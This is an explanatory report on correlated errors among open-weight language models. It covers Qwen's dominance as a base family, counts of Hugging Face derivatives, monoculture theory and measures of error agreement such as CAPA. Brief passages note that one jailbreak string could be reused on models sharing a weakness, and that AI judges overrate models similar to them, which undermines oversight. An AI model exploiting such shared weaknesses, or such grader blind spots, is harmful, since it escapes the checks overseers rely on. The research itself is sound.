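# Shared base models and training data as sources of correlated failure among open-weight models

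## What open-weight models have in common and why it matters for backup

An open-weight model is a language model that anyone can download and run. The download contains the model's trained parameters, or "weights", which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or another company, and users reach it over a network. Hosted services can go down, change without much notice, raise prices and close accounts. A downloaded model doesn't have these problems, so it is an obvious fallback.

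How useful a fallback model is depends on what went wrong. If the hosted service is down for the afternoon, almost any competent model will do. If the service gave a wrong answer, a second model helps only if it tends to be right where the first was wrong. Thousands of open-weight models are available, but many descend from a few families, especially Qwen. Running one's own open model can cover for an outage of a central service, but it may not protect against that service's errors.

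People who build open models tend to emphasize the risk of losing access to models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a Swiss public model, presents openly built infrastructure as "the alternative to dependence on a few providers". That seems right as a claim about access. Whether the models' errors are independent is a separate question that depends on how the models were built.

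### From web text to a downloadable model

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The pretrained model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but mostly just continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and often finishes with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. These post-training stages also include safety training, which uses examples and preferences to teach the model to refuse requests such as those for help with a weapon. The developer then publishes the weights.

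Few developers document all of this, but the Allen Institute for AI did in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a third added 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. The team made three lines of models from that one base: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one for research on reinforcement learning. The larger reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Roughly 47 of those days went into the base and nine into everything after it. Starting from a finished base skips most of this work, which is a large part of why so many people do it.

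A derivative is built from an existing open-weight model. It may be a fine-tune (the model trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset), an adapter (a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the original weights), a merge of several models' weights, or a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware. The model it starts from is its base model, which can be the raw pretrained model or an already instruction-tuned release. A derivative of an instruction-tuned release also starts with the first developer's safety training, including any gaps in it.

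Separate models can share base weights, pretraining data, and teacher outputs. Two companies that have never shared weights may still have trained on the same public web crawl. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher), so rival products can have the same teacher. Other models' outputs can also enter at other stages of training. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues built preference data from answers generated by a set of response models.

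Outsiders can rarely check how much data two models share. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 indicators of pretraining disclosure. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19. Only one of them met the standard for disclosing its public datasets, and none provided access to the training code or enough information to reproduce the data. The other 14 releases, which publish data and code along with the weights, scored between 14 and 18. So for most open-weight models, researchers have to infer the overlap from how the models behave.

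Models can share wrong answers, biases and exploitable weaknesses, and each causes a different problem. If two models give the same wrong answer, using one to check the other won't catch the error. If they share a bias about a group of people, their agreement looks like confirmation. If they share an exploitable weakness, an attacker can develop one attack, such as a string of text that gets a forbidden request past the safety training, and reuse it on every system with that weakness.

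### What sharing does to the odds

Suppose three models each err on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three err together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of questions. Now suppose that all three err on the same 5% of questions and that the rest of their errors are independent. Each model still errs on 10% overall, so it misses 5.3% of the remaining questions, and the overlap of all three there adds only about 0.01% of the total. Together they fail on about 5% of questions, fifty times as often as if all their errors were independent.

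For a backup, the more useful number is the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. If errors are independent, that chance is 10%. If the models all fail on the same 5% of questions, it is about 53%, so the backup fails slightly more than half the time it is needed. Majority voting also becomes less reliable, with at least two of the three models wrong on 5.8% of questions in the shared case, compared with 2.8% in the independent one. Adding more models doesn't help much, because the joint failure rate can't fall below 5% if every new model fails on those same questions.

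None of this shows up in a table of accuracy scores, where all the models get 90% in both cases.

### Why everyone picks the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The familiar worry about monoculture comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy the harvest of a region that plants a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether algorithmic monoculture could do harm without a comparable shock, even if the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available.

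In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can rank the candidates itself, with some error, or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranked the candidates itself, it would get its own first choice whenever the two lists had different top candidates. When the two rankings are equally accurate, that first choice is worth more on average under many plausible kinds of error, so the second firm prefers its own ranking.

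As the algorithm's accuracy rises, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well by using it too or by ranking candidates itself. But a firm that ranks for itself does worse against a rival using the algorithm than against one that also ranks for itself, because a rival with a better list more often takes the best candidate first. So both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. If its accuracy rises slightly further, using it becomes each firm's best choice whatever the other does, yet the two firms still hire worse people than they would without it.

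The effect is real but can be small. In one worked case with three candidates, the loss was about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average payoff was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, the effect disappears. Raghavan has since returned to the subject, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring market and also finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

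The hiring result doesn't apply directly to language models, because two clinics that put the same question to the same model are not competing for the answer. But the incentive is the same. Each organisation, choosing alone, has good reason to take the strongest base model available, and none bears all the harm from the lost variety.

One of Hedden and Raghavan's objections to the case against monoculture is that it assumes separate algorithms would err independently. They find this implausible, partly because developers tend to train on overlapping datasets. This works well as a defence of monoculture, because it means there was less variety to lose than the critics thought, but it also means that an independent backup is harder to find.

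### Similar systems as well as identical ones

Very few organisations run exactly the same system, so the definition must be broadened to be useful for open-weight models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends monoculture to systems that are built similarly and proposes the component-sharing hypothesis: "If deployed algorithmic systems share components, outcome homogenization will increase". Outcome homogenization means that the same people get the bad result from every system. The paper measures it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A value of 1 means no excess joint failure, and the three-model example above scores about 50.

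The first experiments tested shared training data, using standard datasets about credit, census records and law students. In one condition, the models for several prediction tasks were all trained on a single sample of people. In the other, each model was trained on its own sample of the same population. Using a single sample generally produced more joint failure, though not in every run. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

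The results for shared models were less clear. The team built classifiers to detect attributes such as earrings or necklaces in celebrity photographs, either from scratch or on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. The hypothesis predicted more joint failure among the classifiers built on CLIP, but they failed together less than those built from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the from-scratch models picked up quirks of the photo collection and that CLIP's much broader training reduced this effect. Among the CLIP-based classifiers, those that left its weights frozen failed together more than those that retrained all of them. A similar experiment with the text model RoBERTa also found the most joint failure with frozen weights.

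This is decent evidence that sharing can matter, but we cannot infer much from it about how much sharing matters for today's language models. The systems were small by current standards, and the models within each group did different tasks, whereas a backup has to answer the same question as the model it replaces.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains how shared training data can cause correlated failures. If a rare group is missing from the training sample, every model that learns from that sample lacks the evidence to treat the group correctly, so all of them may fail on its members while scoring well overall. By the paper's formula, a group that makes up one in 10,000 of the population is absent from a random sample of 10,000 people about 37% of the time, and reducing that to 1% takes a sample of roughly 46,000. Retraining on the same data with a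 different random start can fix errors caused by the randomness of training, but not errors caused by missing examples.

### Joint failure in deployed systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for joint failure in commercial services that real customers were using. They took records of the predictions of services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022, with three competing services for each task. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than independence would predict. Four of the eleven give an idea of the range (the column for independent errors multiplies the three error rates):

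| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP, sentiment of text | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| WAIMAI, sentiment of text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB, emotion in faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |

On SHOP the excess is about 43-fold. It is smaller in the lower rows of the table, partly because weak systems often fail together by chance. Toups and colleagues note that the joint failure rate was often around half the error rate of the best service, the same proportion as in the invented example of three models.

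Improvements to one service did little to fix the cases that all three services got wrong. When a service improved, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors were failing, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Amazon's sentiment service cut its error rate on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, but the number of joint failures did not change because it fixed 78 and created 78 new ones.

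Why the services failed together is much less clear. Toups and colleagues couldn't test for shared components because the companies disclose too little about how they build their products. Difficulty explains some of the joint failures. They were more common on faces whose expression human annotators disagreed about, but they also occurred on faces that nearly everyone read the same way. Difficulty alone could explain the joint failures only if about a quarter of all cases were about three and a half times as error-prone as average. Humans also fail together. On a set of skin-lesion images, two dermatologists were right and wrong on the same cases even more often than two diagnostic models were.

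The same doubt applies to language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. But whether models agree more than expected depends on the null model, the assumption about how often independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed 72 models on 14,042 exam questions with a null model that allowed some questions to be harder than others. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

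But in their second experiment, when they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among those models shrank to noise, then returned as they added other developers' models to the pool. When every model in a family misses a question, results from that family alone can't show whether the question is hard or the models share a weakness.

Knowing which explanation is right might help someone choosing a backup, though it doesn't help someone whose three models have all failed. If a question is hard for any current model, switching models won't help. But if the models fail because they share weights, training text or a teacher model, a model that doesn't share these has a fair chance of getting it right.

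## How many open models descend from the same few families

Most developers who release open-weight models put them on Hugging Face, a company website where anyone can publish or download a model. By late 2026 the site held more than three million public models, according to Ifeng's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's fall report. But people hardly use most of those models, and a few families supply the base for most new ones. This narrows the choice for someone who wants a second model to check the first.

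*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) probably has the most careful public count of which models developers build on. It follows about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and records which of them developers use as the base for new derivatives each month. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives started from a Qwen model, 11% from a Llama model and about 10% from one of Google's Gemma models. The rest started from models by Mistral, DeepSeek and many smaller developers.

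### One default after another

Qwen's lead is fairly new. In January 2024, Qwen had 1% of new derivatives. Mistral was the default then, and its share had peaked at 57% the month before, thanks to Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and Llama's share peaked at 44% in August. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 that September. Qwen also led in June 2024, but they attribute most of that spike to spam. Qwen 3 followed in April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 in February 2026, and new releases from Google and Mistral did little to slow Qwen's rise.

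Developers were already concentrated on one model family in 2023, and the main change since then is which family they use. Old defaults also remain in use. In early 2026, Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western open models, even though Meta no longer updated them, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026).

Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, when Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined. Hugging Face's summer report, which the analyst firm Constellation Research quoted, put the number at 151,448 in August. Google came second with 82,506. Developers had been adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January. At that pace the total would pass 170,000 by the end of November, which matches the figure Ifeng gives from the fall report.

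In the first seven months of 2026, US organisations made most of their open models above 100 billion parameters by fine-tuning, compressing, converting or adapting Chinese ones, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of the summer report. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 models in that period, many of them tuned to run well on the company's own chips. AMD uploaded many converted models above 100 billion parameters but no original one of that size. These conversions show that AMD wants people to run the models on its hardware, but they are little evidence of whether American companies can train their own.

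The publisher's name is a poor guide to a model's base. According to Interconnects, the coding company Cursor fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had been downloaded 24.7 million times by May 2026, by training a Qwen model further on the outputs of its own R1. A team that paired it with another Qwen model for variety would be using the same base family twice.

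### How a derivative gets counted

A model's page on Hugging Face can carry a base_model tag, which identifies the parent model it was derived from. Lambert and Brand use this tag to count derivatives, but only include those whose parent is on their list of 1,500 models. They also require more than five downloads, which excludes abandoned experiments and some spam, and leave out copies that were only repackaged to run on a personal computer, in formats such as GGUF and MLX.

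Leaving out repackaged copies makes sense for learning what developers choose to build on, but it is less helpful for studying correlated failure, because two people running different GGUF copies of one Qwen model are running nearly the same model. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short news summary of the summer report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen's own team published 54. If the 151,448 derivatives include these conversions, they make up almost a fifth of the total.

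Another difficulty is that people often fine-tune a copy instead of the original. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's. A fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may therefore show up as a derivative of Unsloth. Lambert and Brand's rule about parents could exclude such a model.

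Counting by uploader makes the field look more varied than it is. Independent developers' share of all downloads on Hugging Face rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, but the company says that many of them compress, adapt and redistribute other developers' base models.

Measuring a model family's full share requires tracing copies back to the original model. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, did this for downloads. It attributed 51% of the language-model downloads it tracked in September 2026 to Qwen, up from 29% a year earlier, and found that 38% of Qwen's downloads were of copies on other people's accounts. Because the analysis was automated, it deserves less weight than Lambert and Brand's work, but it supports the same conclusion.

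A looser definition of a derivative can nearly double the total. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The larger count probably includes some derivatives whose makers never filled in the base_model field. It could also include models that use Qwen's architecture but not its weights.

In August, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's total from the same week, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The company gave the figure in an emailed statement that didn't explain how it counted. It may be using a looser definition or including models on other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Either would make the number hard to compare with the others, so it's safer to rely on Hugging Face's.

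Company totals also include models outside a company's main family. The August count for Qwen was 2.6 times Meta's but 4.7 times Llama's, because Meta has published many models besides Llama. This may also explain why Google looks stronger in Hugging Face's totals than Gemma does in Lambert and Brand's monthly shares.

These counts omit private derivatives, such as Composer, and public ones whose makers give no hint of their origin. Finding undeclared lineage requires testing the models themselves.

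### About two families' worth of variety

The effective number of families is a simple summary of shares like these. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each family's share. That sum is the chance that two derivatives picked at random come from the same family. If ten families had 10% each, the sum would be 0.1 and the effective number would be ten, whereas if one family had nearly all the derivatives, the effective number would be close to one.

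In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured the concentration of Hugging Face downloads with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares that economists use to judge how concentrated a market is. They found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share since 2022, first to independent developers and then to Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek and Qwen might be starting a new round of consolidation.

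For new derivatives in February 2026, Qwen contributes 0.69², or 0.476, to the sum of squared shares, and Llama contributes 0.11², or 0.012. The other 20% adds almost nothing if it is split among very many families, and 0.04 if it all belongs to one. The sum is therefore between 0.49 and 0.53, which makes the effective number of families about two. Two derivatives picked at random from that month's uploads had roughly an even chance of coming from the same family, and three would all be Qwen about a third of the time.

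The same arithmetic gives rough ranges for other dates. In the table, the low figure applies if the unnamed share belongs to as few families as possible, none of them larger than the leader. The high figure applies if very many families share it. The last row measures use instead of derivatives and counts each developer as one family. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies.

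| What the shares measure | Named shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives, December 2023 | Mistral 57% | 2.0 to 3.1 |
| New derivatives, August 2024 | Llama 44% | 2.5 to 5.2 |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Llama 11% | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% | 3.6 to 5.9 |

Variety among new derivatives was already low when Mistral led, and may have been as low as it is now. February 2026 could also have been unusually concentrated, because Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that month and new releases attract fine-tunes. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share between May 2025 and March 2026 as 40% or more and growing slowly. If Qwen had 40%, Llama and Gemma had 10% each, and no other family had more than 10%, the effective number of families would be around five. A range of two to five therefore describes that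 period better than a single figure of two.

### One family, many models

A bigger problem with the number is that each family contains many models. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open models, and the Qwen 3 series alone has 66. They come in many sizes and several generations, which developers usually train separately. The smallest Qwen 3 model and a large Qwen 2.5 model have the same developer and probably share a good deal of training data, but their fine-tunes start from different weights.

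Downloads are also spread widely within the Qwen family. By May 2026, one 2-billion-parameter model had 207 million downloads, a 1.5-billion one had 175 million, a 7-billion one had 134 million and a 0.6-billion one had 108 million.

If Qwen's 69% of new derivatives were split evenly among ten separately trained models, each would have 6.9%, and the squares of these shares would add up to 0.048. With everything else unchanged, the effective number would rise from two to between 10 and 17.

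Which number to use depends on the failure. If an attacker tailors an attack to one model's exact weights, that model's derivatives are most at risk, and the larger number is closer to the truth. If Alibaba's training data left something out, or its methods gave every Qwen model the same bias, two is closer. Even two could be too high for some failures, because rival families can share web text and teacher models. The right number also depends on how much of a base model's behaviour survives fine-tuning.

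### What people actually run

The number of derivatives uploaded also doesn't measure how much people use them. Wallstreetcn reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Many of the Qwen derivatives in the totals must therefore be models that almost nobody runs.

Downloads are also an imprecise measure of use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever anything requests a model's files, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch a small model can inflate its count. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find the same broad trends in the usage data they could get.

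The trends match for countries but not for individual developers. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model tokens and Xiaomi 27.2%, while Qwen, the leader by far in derivatives, was behind both. Xiaomi's share came from a single model, MiMo-V2-Flash, released only the month before. Developers can also lose share quickly. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had up to 75.6% of tokens in June 2025, and Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most used open models, however, so some people were presumably still using Llama.

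Model size explains much of the gap between the two measures. Qwen has 44% of downloads among models below 10 billion parameters, which people can run on their own machines. DeepSeek has 47% among models above 250 billion, which most people have to reach through a service. OpenRouter has no record of a small Qwen model running on someone's laptop, and a count of derivatives misses a large DeepSeek model that thousands of people use without modifying it.

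Chinese developers still appear to dominate this kind of use in more recent figures. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In the same month, DeepSeek overtook Google as the most requested developer on the service.

For someone choosing a fallback, the likely overlap therefore depends on the kind of model they need. A team looking for a small model to run itself will repeatedly encounter Qwen, while one renting access to a large open model is more likely to end up with DeepSeek or whichever Chinese release is popular at the time.

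### Families with their own pretraining

Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss are the best-known alternatives to Qwen. Several less common families also appear to have been pretrained independently, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

The evidence for a separate origin is strongest for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger and colleagues documented its pretraining stage by stage, so the evidence includes more than its name.

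Apertus, the Swiss public model, also has a strong claim to a separate start. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, so anyone willing to take the time can inspect what went into it. But Apertus isn't separate in every respect, because Xu and colleagues used answers from other models to build part of the later training data for version 1.5.

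The other three come from American companies. According to Wallstreetcn, the summer report's main examples of original US models above 100 billion parameters were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. The largest Nemotron 3 model has 561 billion parameters and Inkling has 952 billion. Hugging Face's classification is reasonable evidence that none of the three is a reworked Chinese model, but it is weaker than a training record that outsiders can inspect. Anyone relying on one of these models for independence should look for such a record first.

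The classification also applies to particular models, not to everything a company publishes. Nemotron 3, for example, is only part of what Nvidia released in 2026. Nor does the classification automatically carry over to newer models. In the second half of 2026, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Thinking Machines released Inkling-2-Mini, and Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Each release needs to be checked separately, because a new name or version number can mean either a new round of pretraining or more training on top of an existing model.

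Few people use these families so far. Lambert and Brand report that Nvidia's models gained 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, and the Allen Institute's gained 14.8 million. Qwen's total by then was 942 million, though over a longer period. According to Ifeng, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had added 2.4 million downloads by the end of November 2026, and the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer had added 1.25 million.

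Low adoption leaves a model with fewer derivatives but doesn't make it a worse backup. A team that needs a model for a specialised task may find plenty of ready-made ones based on Qwen but have to fine-tune an Olmo or Apertus model itself.

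## How often different models make the same mistakes

Counting base families gives only a rough idea of which models will fail together. It is more direct to give many models the same questions and compare their wrong answers. Some public leaderboards make this easy by publishing every model's answer to every question. Researchers who have used this data find that models share far more wrong answers than random guessing would produce, but they disagree about how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

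### Two measures of shared error

Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer, counted over the questions both get wrong:

error agreement = (questions on which both give the same wrong answer) ÷ (questions both get wrong)

If two models both get the same 100 questions wrong and choose the same wrong option on 42 of them, their error agreement is 0.42. Two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time on four-option questions, which have three wrong options, and a ninth of the time on ten-option questions.

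Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Someone who uses the second model to check the first would miss these errors because the answers match. If the wrong answers differ, the user can at least tell that one of the models has made a mistake.

Error agreement doesn't measure how often two models fail together. Two models that both fail on only one question in 1,000 have an error agreement of 1 if they give the same wrong answer to it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for this by considering all the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong. The share of these questions on which both give the same wrong answer equals the share that both get wrong multiplied by the error agreement. Suppose at least one model gets 100 questions wrong,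 both get 50 of those wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 20. The share with the same wrong answer is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2.

A model also assigns a probability to each option, and looking only at its top choice throws that information away. If one model gives 51% to option A and 49% to option B, and another gives 49% and 51%, their answers differ although the models hardly do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It starts from the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities:

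observed agreement = the average, over all questions, of the sum over the options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

The next step is to work out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let n be the number of options:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

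The product a₁ × a₂ covers agreement on the right answer, and the rest covers agreement on a wrong one. Then:

CAPA = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. Positive values, up to a maximum of 1, mean they agree more often than that, and negative values mean they agree less often.

CAPA and the usual estimate of how often models would make the same error by chance both assume that unconnected models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA also assumes that every question is equally hard. Most of the dispute is about these assumptions.

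### Results from two leaderboards

The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues comes from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that covers both open-weight and hosted models. Their other leaderboard dataset is more useful here because it is mostly open-weight models. They took the 500 most accurate models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, dropped those without usable data, then kept every model from a major developer and at most five from any individual, which left 349. More than 80% of the questions in this set had ten options, so the chance level is much lower than in HELM.

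They also ran a regression on all the pairs of models to see which features went with higher error agreement:

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Error agreement by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Mean error agreement observed | 0.423 | 0.600 |
| Regression intercept | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not available |
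| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 |

The intercept is roughly the prediction for two models of average accuracy that come from different companies and, in the Hugging Face data, have different architectures. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs in HELM.

In the appendix, "architecture" means the name of the software class that loads the model, such as LlamaForCausalLM, not the base model. The class identifies a design but does not establish where the weights came from. Falcon3 and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model both count as Llama. So do all sizes of Llama, although fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models start from different weights. Related models can also be in different classes. Two fine-tunes whose names identify them as versions of Microsoft's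 Phi-3-medium are in the Mistral class, while Microsoft's own Phi-3-medium is in the Phi-3 class.

"Company" probably has a similar problem, because it appears to mean whoever published the model. If so, an individual's fine-tune of a Qwen model would share weights with Alibaba's original but count as coming from a different company. The extra 0.076 for a shared architecture is therefore an average over pairs that also share weights and pairs that don't. The effect of shared weights alone could well be larger.

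The errors of some pairs of models suggest a shared origin. In HELM, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and its text-only Llama 3.1 70B had an error agreement of 0.97, which makes sense because Meta built the vision model on the text-only one. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions in the test, yet Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. Independent training seems a very unlikely explanation for such a close match, but the answers alone don't show what the link is.

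### Most of the excess has no declared cause

The average pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded chance by 0.296. The average pair that shared neither a company nor an architecture exceeded it by 0.271, about nine-tenths as much. Choosing a backup model from another company with another architecture therefore avoids only a small part of the excess, at least on this kind of question.

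Even models with different names and designs may share pretraining data or teacher models. The excess could also come from the questions, if some of them tend to draw the same wrong answer from any model. A regression on company, architecture, size and accuracy can't separate these explanations.

In HELM, error agreement is much more strongly linked to models' accuracy than to whether they come from the same company. Two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy have a predicted error agreement of about 0.74. This is worrying for anyone who wants two strong models to check each other. But the link with accuracy is hard to interpret, because models have fewer joint failures as they improve, and the remaining ones may be on unusual questions.

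A second set of regressions in Kim and colleagues' appendix covers all questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong. For an average pair with no declared shared component, both models give the same wrong answer on about 24% of these questions on both leaderboards. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to 26% on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 32% on HELM. Greater accuracy in only one model barely changes the Hugging Face figure. By this measure, more accurate models still share more of their errors, but the increase is smaller than in the first set of regressions.

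Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that a developer's own fine-tunes and distilled models would not inflate the result. Similarity clearly rose with capability. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and using a different architecture, such as Mamba, did not seem enough to avoid it. Their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the result is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

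Shared errors also matter when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models judge free-form answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy, and the effect extended beyond the judge's own model family. Kim and colleagues explain that this kind of inflation occurs because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct.

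### Hard questions and tempting answers

The chance figure of one third for HELM assumes that the three wrong options are equally attractive, which exam writers try hard to avoid. If every question had one tempting wrong option that attracted three-quarters of all errors, and the other two split the rest evenly, two unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer on about 59% of the questions they both missed (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²). That is almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues observed.

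Differences in question difficulty can also make models look more similar than they are. For example, two models might answer a set of yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard. Both models get every easy question right. On the hard half, each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, so each is 80% accurate overall. They agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones (0.6² + 0.4²), or 76% of all questions. A null model based only on their accuracy predicts 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Both models fail on 8% of all questions, while the null model predicts 4%. If each assigns probability 1 to the answer it gives, their CAPA is 0.25, even though the only thing they have in common is which questions are hard for them.

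Jo and colleagues deal with difficulty by borrowing a method from educational testing, item response theory. Their null model has this form:

probability that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues fit these numbers to the data, subtract the predicted result from the actual one for every model and item, and check whether the differences are correlated between models. This analysis removed much of the apparent correlation in HELM. The correlation stayed high when they fixed dᵢ at zero, which gave all items the same difficulty, so the reduction came from accounting for differences in difficulty.

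They also treated each answer option as a separate item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A wrong option that many models choose then counts as a hard item. This is reasonable if the question writer made the option tempting, but more doubtful if the models choose it because they all learned the same misconception from the web. The null model estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so it would count that misconception as difficulty too.

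Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models looked independent when no other models were in the pool. They then repeated the test on models whose similarity they controlled, training 57 simple prediction models on income data, 40 of them random forests. When they analysed the forests alone, the correlation among these very similar models looked like noise. It reappeared when they added models of other kinds. The forests' shared mistakes had looked like the result of difficult cases until other models got those cases right.

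They also proved that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement. So a finding that the excess agreement has disappeared means little unless there is good reason to think the null model is the right one.

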